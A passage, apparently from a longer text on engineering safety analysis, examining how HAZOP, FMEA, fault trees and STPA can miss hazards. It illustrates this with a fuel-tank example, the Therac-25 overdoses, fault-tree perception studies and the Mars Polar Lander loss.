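"Less" covers the first case and "more" covers the last. "No" and "reverse" name zero and negative flows, which a team can easily forget if it only asks about "less".

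A similar argument works for the substances in the line. If they differ from the intended ones, either an intended substance is missing or an unintended one is present. "Part of" covers a missing substance, "as well as" covers an extra one, and "other than" covers a replacement, in which both happen. Many teams add "early", "late", "before" and "after", which cover timing and sequence in the same way.

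Once a team has chosen a node, a parameter and an intended range, the guide words cover every departure from that range. But a hazard list based on them is complete only if the nodes and parameters include everything that matters and the team studies every way people operate the plant. The team must also recognise the causes and consequences of each deviation, and the design must be safe when everything goes as intended.

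### Nodes, parameters and ways of operating

A team can only choose nodes that it knows about. Mocellin and colleagues point out that a HAZOP considers only the components and activities that appear on the design drawings or other documents. The tank's hose connection is on the drawings, so a careful team would include it. If a site manager later welds on a second connection and nobody updates the drawings, the team will have no node for it and won't find it by applying guide words.

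The choice of parameters causes a similar problem. Fuel moving quickly through a pipe can build up a static charge and produce a spark, but charge is not among the review's twenty parameters. A team may still notice this hazard when they consider the consequences of "more flow", but the argument that all possible flows are covered does not show whether the team will.

Start-up, shutdown and maintenance need separate study because the intended conditions are different. While cleaning the tank, a technician might tie up the float switch and run the pump by hand. The pump then does what the technician wants, but without the switch's protection. The New South Wales guidelines ask teams to consider start-up, shutdown and commissioning, but practice has not always followed such advice. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies for *Hazard and Operability Study of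 Offshore Installations* and found that the companies handled unusual operating modes inconsistently. The researchers judged some companies' procedures deficient, although these modes are likely to be distinctly more hazardous than normal running. The companies were not a representative sample, so the survey shows that the problem existed but not how common it was.

The amount of work may explain some of this. Suppose the tank's team has five nodes, six parameters and seven guide words, which makes 210 cells. At three minutes a cell, studying normal operation takes ten and a half hours, or three half-day sessions. Mocellin and colleagues name six kinds of operation to consider for each node, including reduced throughput and emergency shutdown. Studying all six would take 63 hours, or eighteen half-days. The team can skip the many cells that make no sense, but the study could still take more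 than a week.

In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) describes a shortage of time as one of two common problems in his experience of the method. To save time, he allows teams to agree at the outset that certain failures are too unlikely to be credible, such as a leak between the two sides of a particular type of heat exchanger. The team then rules out a hazard before the search begins, which may be sensible for that leak, but a later reader can question the decision only if the team wrote it down. Feltoe does tell leaders to report whatever the team did not study.

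### Causes that nobody thinks of

Even when the team has listed every deviation, it still has to work out what could cause each one. The New South Wales guidelines include a flow chart in which the team asks whether more flow is possible. If nobody can think of a cause, the team is likely to answer no and move on. This is very close to negation as failure, the rule by which a program treats a statement as false because it cannot prove it. But a program can check every possible proof in a small database, whereas the team has checked only the causes that came to mind.

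Mocellin and colleagues write that HAZOP gives no guidance on finding the events that start a deviation, so teams brainstorm using their engineering judgement. They suggest software with a library of common starting events. That should help with ordinary causes, though a library is also a finite list. How often real teams miss causes has to be measured, since it can't be deduced from the logic of the guide words.

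HAZOP gives a team several chances to notice the same cause. A clogged filter can come up under "less flow" in the fill line and again under "more pressure" at the pump. Rushton and colleagues consider this redundancy a strength, but add that repetition makes meetings tedious and can reduce the team's interest in proposing new causes. Feltoe asks leaders to have the stamina to give the last guide word as much care as the first.

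A team can also make the search for causes less important by protecting against the deviation itself. If the team responds to "more flow" only by forbidding larger replacement pumps, it protects the tank from one cause. A valve that limits the flow to 200 litres a minute protects the tank from a larger pump, a faulty speed control and any other cause upstream of the valve. The team gets the full benefit of the argument that "more" covers every excessive flow only if it limits the flow itself, because its list of causes is incomplete.

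Readers of the minutes cannot always tell whether the team examined a cell or skipped it. Some companies in the offshore survey recorded only items that required action. Others recorded every hazard, including those the design already controlled, and still others made an entry for every guide word even when they found no hazard. The New South Wales guidelines accept reporting by exception in most cases because it saves secretarial work and draws attention to the problems, but they call for safeguards to be recorded even where no action is necessary.

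Reporting by exception works like Reiter's school database, which recorded who taught whom and left readers to infer who did not. A reader who finds nothing about "reverse flow" in the minutes may conclude that it is harmless, when the team may not have considered it. Recording every guide word removes this ambiguity but adds many dull entries. Even a full record does not show that the team thought of every cause of a deviation.

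### Does "other than" keep the list open?

HAZOP's last guide word, "other than", covers anything that happens in place of the design intention, so the team can record a deviation that the first six guide words did not bring up. The seventh condition in the FMEA procedures does the same for unusual failures. If these entries covered everything else, neither method would make a closed-world assumption about deviations or failure modes.

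But the participants have to turn "other than" into particular events. A team studying the fill line might write "petrol instead of diesel", agree on a label for the supply tank, and move on. The cell now looks complete, but it doesn't cover a second wrong liquid, or a contractor who uses the fill line to flush out cleaning fluid. Rushton and colleagues say that some guide words have a catch-all quality that is "hard to do justice to", which seems a fair description of this cell. The introduction to IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, describes the technique as a way "to stimulate the imagination of participants". Stimulating their imagination can produce new entries, but it doesn't protect against events that nobody imagines.

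So "other than" is best understood as a prompt. It keeps the discussion open for a few more minutes, but the record still contains only what the team thought of. An entry such as "other liquid, not identified" would keep the list open too, if it came with a control, such as the operator testing a sample of every delivery and rejecting anything that isn't diesel. The corresponding step in an FMEA is to give unlisted failures a mode share, which requires the listed shares to add up to less than one.

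The prompt is still useful despite this criticism, because without "other than" the team might never have thought of petrol. But people who see a completed table may trust it more than they should. Mocellin and colleagues warn that HAZOP's formal structure can give practitioners a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) write that FMEA and HAZOP "do not guarantee completeness", and that only a system approach can provide completeness across plant, people and procedures. A broader approach would probably not avoid the problem entirely, since its users must also decide what belongs to the system.

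### Accidents that do not fit the table

Each row of an FMEA covers one failure, and analysts trace its effects on the assumption that nothing else has gone wrong. The New South Wales guidelines therefore call FMEA ineffective at finding combinations of equipment failures that lead to accidents.

The American procedures make some exceptions. If operators cannot detect a failure, the analysts must consider what a second failure would do. For example, nobody notices when a float switch jams, because nothing happens. The analysts must then consider what happens if the sensor also reads low, and they find the overflow. They must also consider double failures when they assess a safety device, since its failure matters only after something else has gone wrong.

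FMEA can miss other combinations of faults. Suppose the sensor reads slightly low, and a worn relay lets the pump run for a few seconds after the command to stop. An operator could detect either fault. Either one alone leaves the fuel below the brim, so the worksheet lists its effect as harmless. Together they overflow the tank, and the float switch does not prevent this because its signal passes through the same worn relay. The Department of Defense tells analysts to identify multiple failures with catastrophic or critical results, but the worksheet covers one failure mode at a time and gives them no systematic way to find this combination.

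Adding a row for every combination soon becomes impractical. A system with 200 failure modes has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. Most are harmless, but the analysts would have to examine them to find out.

A HAZOP team is more likely to find the two faults, because both can cause "more level" in the tank. But the team must think of them together, and Mocellin and colleagues say that deviations involving several failures complicate the analysis. They also warn that a team focused on one node may miss that a small deviation there can seriously affect another part of the system.

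Other accidents involve no failure. When a delivery driver overfills the tank through the hose, the hose, the tank and the connection all work as intended, so a parts-based FMEA has no row for the accident. It omits the hot afternoon for the same reason. HAZOP can cover both as "more level", as long as the team has the right nodes and recognises the causes.

HAZOP has a corresponding limit when the design intention is itself dangerous. Suppose a designer puts a petrol tank's vent beside where delivery trucks wait with their engines running. As the tank fills, petrol pushes air and vapour out through the vent. The vapour reaches a hot engine and catches fire, even though the filling rate, the final level and the flow through the vent are all as intended. The team could ask about more vapour, less vapour or reverse flow in the vent, but the fire happens without any of these deviations.

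Somebody at the meeting may still notice the trucks, but the method won't have prompted them to, because no guide word covers normal operation. Feltoe suggests that leaders open a HAZOP by telling the designer that the team assumes "the design is perfect in performing its desired function" and will now try to break it. He wants a separate design review beforehand to establish whether the design works. This division of labour is sensible, but a tank can work as intended while its vent blows petrol vapour at a running engine. A design review would catch this only if the reviewers also asked whether the design was safe when it worked.

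Engineers might avoid this accident by following a code of practice that keeps vents away from engines. The IEC standard presents HAZOP as an addition to such codes and to sound design, not a substitute for them. The completeness of the hazard list then depends partly on the people who wrote the code, who may never have seen a design like this one. The fuel route that Haddon-Cave thought most likely in the Nimrod accident raises the same difficulty, because it didn't require any part to break. Accidents like these are a main reason Leveson developed STPA.

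## Fault trees: what the calculated probability leaves out

A fault tree suits accidents that need several things to go wrong, because the analyst starts from the accident and works back to its causes. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961, when engineers introduced it to study a missile launch control system. Analysts can also use the finished tree to calculate how often the accident should happen. An owner can compare that figure with a target, but it includes only the causes in the tree.

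### From an overflow down to its causes

The analyst writes the unwanted event, called the top event, at the top of the page, then adds the events that could cause it below, joined by gates. The event above an AND gate happens if all the events below the gate happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. The analyst continues downwards until every branch ends in a basic event, which is not broken down any further.

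Analysts choose where to stop expanding a fault tree. Engineers sometimes define a basic event as one they can quantify, such as a resistor that fails open, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) likewise advise analysts who want a probability to go down to component failures for which they can get data. This advice is practical, but it favours causes that already have a failure rate, and a handbook of failure rates is more likely to have a figure for a pump than for a technician's bad habit.

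Someone must also name the top event before the analysis begins. A tree for "the tank overflows" could have hundreds of basic events and still omit a fire that starts when petrol vapour from the vent reaches a hot engine, because that fire can happen without an overflow. The analysts would need a second tree for the fire, and they would draw it only if they had already thought of it.

Analysts also have to decide how much of the world to include. Vesely and colleagues write that the external boundary of the system determines how comprehensive the analysis is, and that analysts who lack the time, money or staff for a large system must move the boundary inward. If the tank's analysts draw it around the pump and its controls, they exclude hose deliveries and hot afternoons before they build the tree.

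Inside that boundary, the tank overflows if the level control fails and the float switch fails too. The level control can fail because of the sensor (S) or the controller (C). If F stands for a failure of the float switch, then

overflow = (S and F) or (C and F).

Each bracketed pair is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. Both events in a pair must occur for that pair to cause an overflow. For a large tree, a computer can find the minimal cut sets by replacing each gate with the events below it and then discarding any combination that contains a smaller one.

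Suppose dangerous sensor faults happen 0.01 times a year, which is close to the 0.0096 in the first FMEA table, and dangerous controller faults happen 0.001 times a year. The float switch fails on one in every hundred occasions when the tank needs it. That would be about right for a switch that jams once in fifty years and that somebody tests every year, since a jam would stay hidden for six months on average. The calculation is then:

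| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and float switch | 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Controller and float switch | 0.001 × 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

This is about one overflow in 9,000 years.

Adding up the cut sets in this way is called the rare-event approximation. For two cut sets A and B, the exact probability that at least one occurs is

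P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The approximation drops the last term, so it counts the overlap twice and gives a slightly high result. Jahanian calls it the most conservative of the upper bounds he derives, but it is conservative only about overlaps between cut sets already on the list. In his worked example, a protective system with seven minimal cut sets, the simple sum and a tighter bound both come to 4.497 × 10⁻⁵. The difference between them is too small to show in four significant figures, and the simple sum makes no allowance for an eighth cut set missing from the list.

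### "If" and "only if"

Jahanian says that the output of an OR gate occurs if one of its inputs occurs. To calculate the output's probability, he also has to assume that the output occurs *only* if one of its inputs does. Adding this assumption is the completion step that Clark identified in databases, and it doesn't change the diagram.

Without "only if", the tank's tree shows only that the tank overflows at least about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, provided that the failure rates are right and the faults are independent. A safety case needs an upper limit on the overflow rate, and the tree cannot give one unless its list of causes is complete.

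Omissions cause larger errors here than in the FMEA table, where the error was limited because the mode shares had to add up to one. Cut set contributions have no fixed total, so leaving one out makes the calculated overflow rate too low, and a tree with no branches would give a rate of zero.

### One maintenance error

Suppose technicians who clean the tank with the float switch tied up and the pump running by hand sometimes forget to put both back to normal, and that this mistake causes an overflow 0.001 times a year. It is a common cause, one event that disables several protections assumed to be independent. If M stands for the mistake, the corrected tree gives

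overflow = (S and F) or (C and F) or M.

Boolean algebra handles M without difficulty once an analyst has named it. M becomes a minimal cut set by itself, and the total rises to

1.1 × 10⁻⁴ + 1 × 10⁻³ = 1.11 × 10⁻³ overflows a year.

That is about one overflow in 900 years, ten times as often as before. The analysts wrongly assumed that only failures of the sensor, the controller and the float switch could defeat both protections. Their failure figures for those three parts were sound and stay the same in the corrected tree.

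The importance of the omission depends on how good the rest of the tank is. The next table adds the same maintenance error to three versions, on the assumption that a technician who ties up one float switch ties up any others as well:

| Protection | Calculated overflows a year | With the maintenance error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level control only | 0.011 | 0.012 | 9% |
| One float switch | 0.00011 | 0.00111 | 10 times |
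| Two float switches | 0.0000011 | 0.0010011 | 910 times |

If p is the calculated rate and u is the rate of overflows from omitted causes, then

true rate ÷ calculated rate = 1 + u/p.

Each extra switch divides p by 100 but leaves u unchanged, so the calculated rate understates the true rate by a larger factor. An owner who fits two switches expects one overflow in about 900,000 years but gets one in about 1,000. To justify the calculated rate, the owner would have to show that the causes missing from the tree together produce less than about one overflow in a million years.

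Jahanian's example has the same weakness. It assumes that two identical valves, which account for about 95% of the calculated failure probability, fail independently. If one valve failure in a hundred had a cause that disabled both, such as the wrong grease, the failure probability would rise by about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than the original total. The example is meant to teach the arithmetic, so this is no criticism of the paper, but engineers who copy the arithmetic need to check that their own components fail independently.

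### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiation therapy machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. The beam current was about 100 times stronger in X-ray mode than in electron mode, and a turntable had to place a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL relied more on software for protection in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all of the earlier model's safety hardware.

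AECL drew up a fault tree for the Therac-25 in March 1983. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) lists its assumptions. AECL claimed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and added that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis". It noted that software does not wear out, and it attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as alpha particles. AECL nevertheless gave the box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and the box labelled "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, and its report did not justify either number.

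Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died. The hospital physicist estimated that the first patient received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 rads in a typical treatment. Leveson and Turner conclude that race conditions played an important part in the accidents. A race condition is a programming error in which the result depends on which of several tasks reaches shared data first. It can occur in a computer with no faulty parts, so AECL's assumptions had excluded it.

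Software's role is less certain in some of the six cases. Nobody carefully investigated the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia. AECL blamed the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, on a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, but its engineers could not reproduce the failure. Leveson and Turner think software was probably responsible there too, because the overdose resembled a later one that investigators attributed to a software error.

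Even so, the accident record is hard to reconcile with the fault tree. If all eleven machines had run day and night from 1983 to 1987, they would have accumulated about 482,000 hours, so they gave at least one overdose per 80,000 hours on average. Leveson and Turner do not give units for AECL's probabilities. If 4 × 10⁻⁹ was an hourly figure, it meant one wrong mode per 250 million hours.

AECL's numbers might still have been reasonable for hardware faults alone. But the box's label, "Computer selects wrong mode", also describes programming errors, which its probability left out. A reader could easily suppose that the box covered every cause, as the FMEA row for a sensor that "sticks at one reading" did.

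After the Hamilton overdose, AECL redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". Four more overdoses followed. Making one cause of accidents 100,000 times rarer reduces accidents by the same factor only if that cause was practically the only one.

The Therac-20 had related software problems, but they injured nobody because its hardware interlocks stopped the beam. No one recognised those problems until after the Therac-25 accidents. The interlocks had protected patients from faults that nobody had listed, which is good evidence for using protections that work whatever the cause.

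*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a later, more cautious analysis by AECL. AECL gave software events a general failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the software's past performance. Using one rate for every kind of software error is hard to defend, and the paper compares it to giving every type of car failure the same rate. But it was a clear improvement on leaving programming errors out. A consultant also inspected the code and could not establish high confidence in the functions that spread the electron beam and selected its energy, so AECL decided to fit interlocks for both that did not depend on the computer.

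The fault trees were useful in that later analysis despite the doubtful rate, because they showed which single faults and combinations of faults could cause an overdose. An engineer can act on a dangerous combination without knowing its probability, but the tree doesn't help with combinations it omits.

### What readers of a shortened tree notice

An incomplete fault tree would be less dangerous if its readers allowed for what was missing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied whether readers do this, using a tree for the event "a car fails to start". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the experiment.

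One group of college students saw a full tree with six main branches: battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems and mischief. A second group's tree lacked starting, ignition and mischief, and a third group's lacked battery, fuel and other engine problems. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays belonged to each branch. Their answers had to add up to 100.

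Students who noticed that causes were missing should have counted them under "all other problems". For the group whose tree omitted starting, ignition and mischief, that branch should have risen from 0.078 of the delays to 0.468, judging by the answers of students who saw the full tree. It only doubled, to roughly 0.16. Students assigned the other 0.31 or so to battery, fuel and other engine problems, the three remaining branches, which made those causes look more important than they had in the full tree.

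The researchers repeated the result in a second study, where people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. This is closer to the problem with a safety case, where a short hazard list can make the whole system look safer.

The researchers also gave the task to professional car mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues report that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems. As with the hose connection in the tank example, they could have described the missing causes but did not think to include them.

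The experiment cannot show which group was nearer the truth, because the figure of 0.468 comes from other students' estimates, not from records of cars that failed to start. People may give a cause too much weight when it has its own branch. Either way, the estimates depended heavily on which branches the researchers chose to print, which is a concern for anyone who has to judge a fault tree.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates of "all other problems":

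- Availability: people judge a category by the examples that come to mind, and few examples of the missing causes do.
- Ambiguity: people think of a missing cause but place it under one of the branches they can see. Someone might count a loose ignition wire as a battery problem, for instance.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

The researchers varied the credibility of the story that accompanied the tree. Separately, they observed which causes people came up with and how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to the estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem where the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

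If this is right, warning readers that a tree may be incomplete will not help much, because the warning does not bring any particular cause to mind. Fischhoff and colleagues had already given such a warning. Asking reviewers to list causes themselves before they see the tree might work better, since the printed branches could not then influence what they recall.

### Omissions that regulators can and cannot measure

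Fault trees are a large part of probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a reactor's core might be damaged. The first major study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, included error bands for its estimates. In 1978, a review committee said it was "certain" the bands were too narrow but could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues quote the committee's reasons, which included poor data and poor statistics. Better data would change the width of the bands for the listed events, but it would not add an event missing from the list.

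The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now treats these as separate problems. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about a risk model. Parameter uncertainty concerns the model's input numbers, such as a failure rate. Model uncertainty concerns how the analysts chose to represent the plant, and completeness uncertainty concerns what they left out.

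In the tank example, the float switch's failure probability might lie anywhere from 0.005 to 0.02, for which the tree gives between 0.55 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ overflows a year. Including the maintenance error raises the rate to 11.1 × 10⁻⁴, five times the top of that range. A range based only on parameter uncertainty can therefore look cautious and still be far from the true rate.

Some omissions are deliberate, such as earthquakes that analysts know about but have not modelled. Drouin and colleagues ask analysts to screen these, first by qualitative reasoning and then, if necessary, with numbers. If even a pessimistic estimate for earthquakes added only one overflow in ten million years, the tank's analysts could leave earthquakes out of the tree without much effect on the total. If the estimate were higher, they would have to model earthquakes or allow for them in some other way.

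Analysts may also be unable to measure an omission they know about. A draft of the NRC guidance mentions factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for analysing, and phenomena that nobody has yet recognised. The unrecognised phenomena are a deeper problem. Without some description of an event, an analyst cannot put a pessimistic limit on its frequency or tell which protections it would defeat. A fault tree has no place for such an event, and any probability assigned to it would be a guess.

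A catch-all entry avoids this difficulty only if the records of similar systems support its probability. Without such evidence, a figure of 10⁻⁶ for everything unknown is no better supported than the 10⁻¹¹ that AECL assigned to the computer selecting the wrong energy.

For this reason, the NRC's 1995 policy is to use risk assessment alongside defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. Drouin and colleagues also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action for what the model may have missed. The tank's owner could follow that advice by investigating every time the float switch cuts the pump. If the switch cut the pump once a year, the owner would know that the estimate of 0.011 level-control failures a year was badly wrong, perhaps because of a cause nobody had listed. But the owner would get no warning of the maintenance error from these records, because a float switch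 that somebody has tied up never cuts the pump.

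## STPA: looking for hazards through the control structure

Analysts who build a fault tree from component failures can easily leave out a float switch that somebody has tied up, because the switch is not broken. STPA is meant to find such causes. Leveson and Thomas argue that the older methods miss them because analysts study each component or chain of events separately and then combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, and affect one another only in direct and known ways. In a system with a lot of software and several operators, each part can do what its designers intended while the parts together cause an accident.

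Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a control problem. Analysts who use it look for dangerous commands and for the many reasons a person or machine might give them, including a broken part.

### Mars Polar Lander

One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, appointed a review board, and published the board's findings as *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

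The lander was supposed to descend on rocket engines and shut them down when it touched the ground. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and this movement could trigger a sensor for a few hundredths of a second. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, treated two positive readings in a row as a landing, and stored the result. About a minute later, 40 metres above the surface, the software began to act on touchdown results. If it had stored a false one, it would have cut the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

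At 40 metres, the software checked for faulty sensors by rejecting any that were signalling touchdown at that moment. The legs had stopped moving by then, so the sensor read correctly and passed, but its earlier false reading was still in memory. Engineers corrected the software for the next lander by adding one line that cleared the false reading.

After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures. JPL reports that each test produced at least one signal longer than 20 milliseconds, which guarantees two positive readings. A signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines. The board had little doubt about the probable cause, although it had no data from the descent and could not rule out six other plausible causes, such as a micrometeoroid hitting the heat shield.

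Whether every component worked as specified depends on which specification is used. The legs and sensors behaved normally. A system requirement stated that the lander must not use touchdown data until it was 12 metres above the surface, a figure engineers later changed to 40. JPL found that the software specification omitted this requirement, although it included the neighbouring ones. The software therefore seems to have met its own specification while violating the system's. The board wrote that the software was "not properly implemented", whereas Leveson and Thomas blame the requirements, and both descriptions are fair.

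The accident is weaker evidence against the older methods than it appears. Leveson and Thomas claim that taking a system apart "cannot identify" such causes. But after Mars Climate Orbiter was lost that September, the laboratory asked more than 50 senior engineers to examine the lander's descent, and their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal. According to JPL, the engineers stopped worrying about the signal when the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. The hazard was on the list, as the Nimrod's hot duct had been, but its control did not work. Nobody had carried out an STPA of the lander, so we can't tell from the accident whether one would have done better.

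The case does support Leveson's point about interactions. A leg test on 16 June 1997 produced the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without considering those signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the meeting. The mechanical engineers had seen the signals and the software engineers knew how the code stored a result, but only someone who knew both facts could have recognized the danger.

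### Losses, hazards and the control structure

An STPA has four steps:

1. Choose the losses to prevent and identify the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands sent and the feedback returned.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard when someone gives or withholds them in a particular context.
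4. Identify the loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct command might not have its intended effect.

(Leveson's earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World*, numbers only the last two.)

For the tank, "fuel above the brim" is a hazard in the first step, but "the sensor sticks" is not, because it names a component and describes a cause. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards for a whole system, because a short list is easier to check for gaps. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "fuel must not rise above the brim". They can add another constraint in case the first is violated, such as "if fuel does rise above the brim, someone must detect it and keep it from burning".

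The hazard "fuel above the brim" covers overflows from the hose and on the hot afternoon, but the fire at the petrol tank's vent needs its own hazard, such as "flammable vapour reaches a source of ignition". Every later result has to trace back to a listed hazard, which provides a check on the list. If analysts find a command that is clearly dangerous but leads to no listed hazard, Leveson and Thomas tell them to consider adding a new hazard. This check can reveal only hazards connected with commands that the analysts examine.

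In the second step, the tank's analysts might draw a control structure with these connections:

| Who or what is in control | Commands | What the commands act on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Start filling, stop filling | Software controller | Fuel level on a screen |
| Software controller | Start the pump, stop the pump | Pump | Level sensor |
| Float switch | Cut the pump | Pump | Height of the float |
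| Maintenance crew | Take out of service, return to service | Float switch | Test result |

The arrows on the diagram show which commands are possible, without assuming that anyone obeys them. Even before the third step, the analysts may notice that the operator gets no feedback about the float switch and could start filling the tank while the crew has the switch tied up.

A control structure leaves out most of the physical layout. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually capture how close components are to one another or how a fire spreads. The tank's diagram would look the same whether the controller and the float switch had separate power supplies or shared one breaker. The diagram also has no place for the distance between the vent and the trucks, so the analysts would have to include the truck drivers and their engines.

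### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, analysts consider four types of unsafe control action for each command. For the crew's command to return the float switch to service, they might find:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The crew does not return the float switch to service after a test |
| Given | The crew returns a float switch that failed its test |
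| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew returns the float switch after filling has started |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because returning the switch is a single act |

The first entry closely resembles the maintenance error that made overflows ten times as frequent in the fault tree example. The analysts found it by putting the crew on the diagram and considering what would happen if the crew omitted any one of its commands, without listing a failure or estimating a probability.

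The entry stays on the list even though the controller normally stops the pump before the float switch has to. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst and keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard should catch it.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but they do not give the proof. One can construct an argument for a single command. Suppose that in a given context a safe command has the right strength and direction, starts within a certain period and ends within another. Then

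unsafe = missing, or unwanted, or wrong in strength or direction, or wrong in its start, or wrong in its end.

STPA sorts unsafe commands into four types: a missing command, an unwanted command, a command that starts at the wrong time, and a command that ends at the wrong time. Leveson and Thomas treat a command with the wrong strength or direction as a subcategory of the second type. A command with none of these faults is safe by definition, so there can be no fifth type.

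The argument resembles the one for HAZOP's "less" and "more", and it depends on similar conditions. Analysts must first name the command and describe its context well enough to tell safe from unsafe. Two commands may be harmless separately but dangerous together, and analysts will notice this only if the context of one includes the other. The four types also do not cover accidents in which every command is right but something prevents one from working, so analysts have to look for those in the fourth step.

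In advice for Japanese users of STPA, 向山 (2025) claims more modestly that working through a template in the third step gives some coverage, while going straight from the diagram to accident scenarios risks large omissions. That seems about right. The advice also lets analysts drop a combination that is logically possible but plainly cannot happen, provided they record the reason.

### Context tables

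Analysts need a way to find the contexts in which a command is unsafe. In *Extending and automating a Systems-Theoretic hazard analysis for requirements generation and analysis*, Thomas wrote that people had been applying STPA ad hoc, and he proposed a formal structure and a systematic procedure. His context tables list every combination of values for the variables the analysts chose. For each combination, the analysts judge whether giving the command would be hazardous, and then whether withholding it would be.

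Suppose the tank also feeds an emergency generator, so running out of fuel is a second hazard. For the command "start the pump", the analysts choose two variables, the fuel level and whether a driver is delivering fuel through the hose:

| Fuel level | Hose delivery | Is starting the pump hazardous? | Is not starting it hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty | None | No | Yes |
| Nearly empty | Under way | Yes | No |
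| Part full | None | No | No |
| Part full | Under way | Yes | No |
| Full | None | Yes | No |
| Full | Under way | Yes | No |

Starting the pump during a delivery is hazardous because the driver has already measured the free space and brought enough fuel to fill it. If the pump also starts, the combined fuel overflows the tank. The delivery and the pumping would each have been safe alone, so analysts who considered them separately could easily have missed the danger.

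A table can also reveal conflicts. Suppose the analysts add a third value for the hose, "delivery interrupted". When the tank is nearly empty, starting the pump is hazardous because the driver may resume delivery at any moment, but not starting it could leave the generator without fuel. Neither choice is safe in that row, so the designer has to change something else, perhaps requiring drivers to disconnect the hose whenever they stop. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas lists completeness and consistency checks among the advantages of making STPA formal.

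If the variables have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ possible values, the full table has

n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

rows. A computer can generate them all, so the analysts can be certain that they have not skipped a combination. They can still give a wrong answer in any row.

They can also choose the values badly. "Part full" includes a tank with room for only five litres, which may be less than the pump delivers while stopping. If so, the "No" in that row is wrong for this tank, though it is correct for most part-full tanks.

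A missing variable causes a similar problem. Without temperature in the table, each row covers both cool mornings and hot afternoons. On a cool morning the pump might fill a part-full tank to the set level, and the fuel might expand and overflow a few hours later. Adding three temperature ranges to the original table would separate these cases and increase the rows from 6 to 18, but nothing in the original table would prompt an analyst to add them. Analysts also have a reason to keep the number of variables small, since each new one multiplies the number of rows.

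In Reiter's terms, a context table still needs a domain closure assumption that the variables and values in the table are the only ones that matter. Thomas's procedure makes that assumption much easier to inspect, because a reviewer can read the column headings and ask whether a missing variable, such as temperature, should be included.

### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons. The controller itself may fail, its procedure or program may be flawed, another controller may give it an unsafe instruction, or its picture of the situation may be wrong. For the crew that does not return the float switch to service, the analysts might write:

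- The only technician on duty falls ill during the test.
- The written procedure ends with "record the result" and never mentions returning the switch.
- A supervisor sends the crew to an urgent job elsewhere.
- Each of two technicians believes that the other has returned the switch.

These call for different remedies. A better procedure would help with the second explanation and do little about the first.

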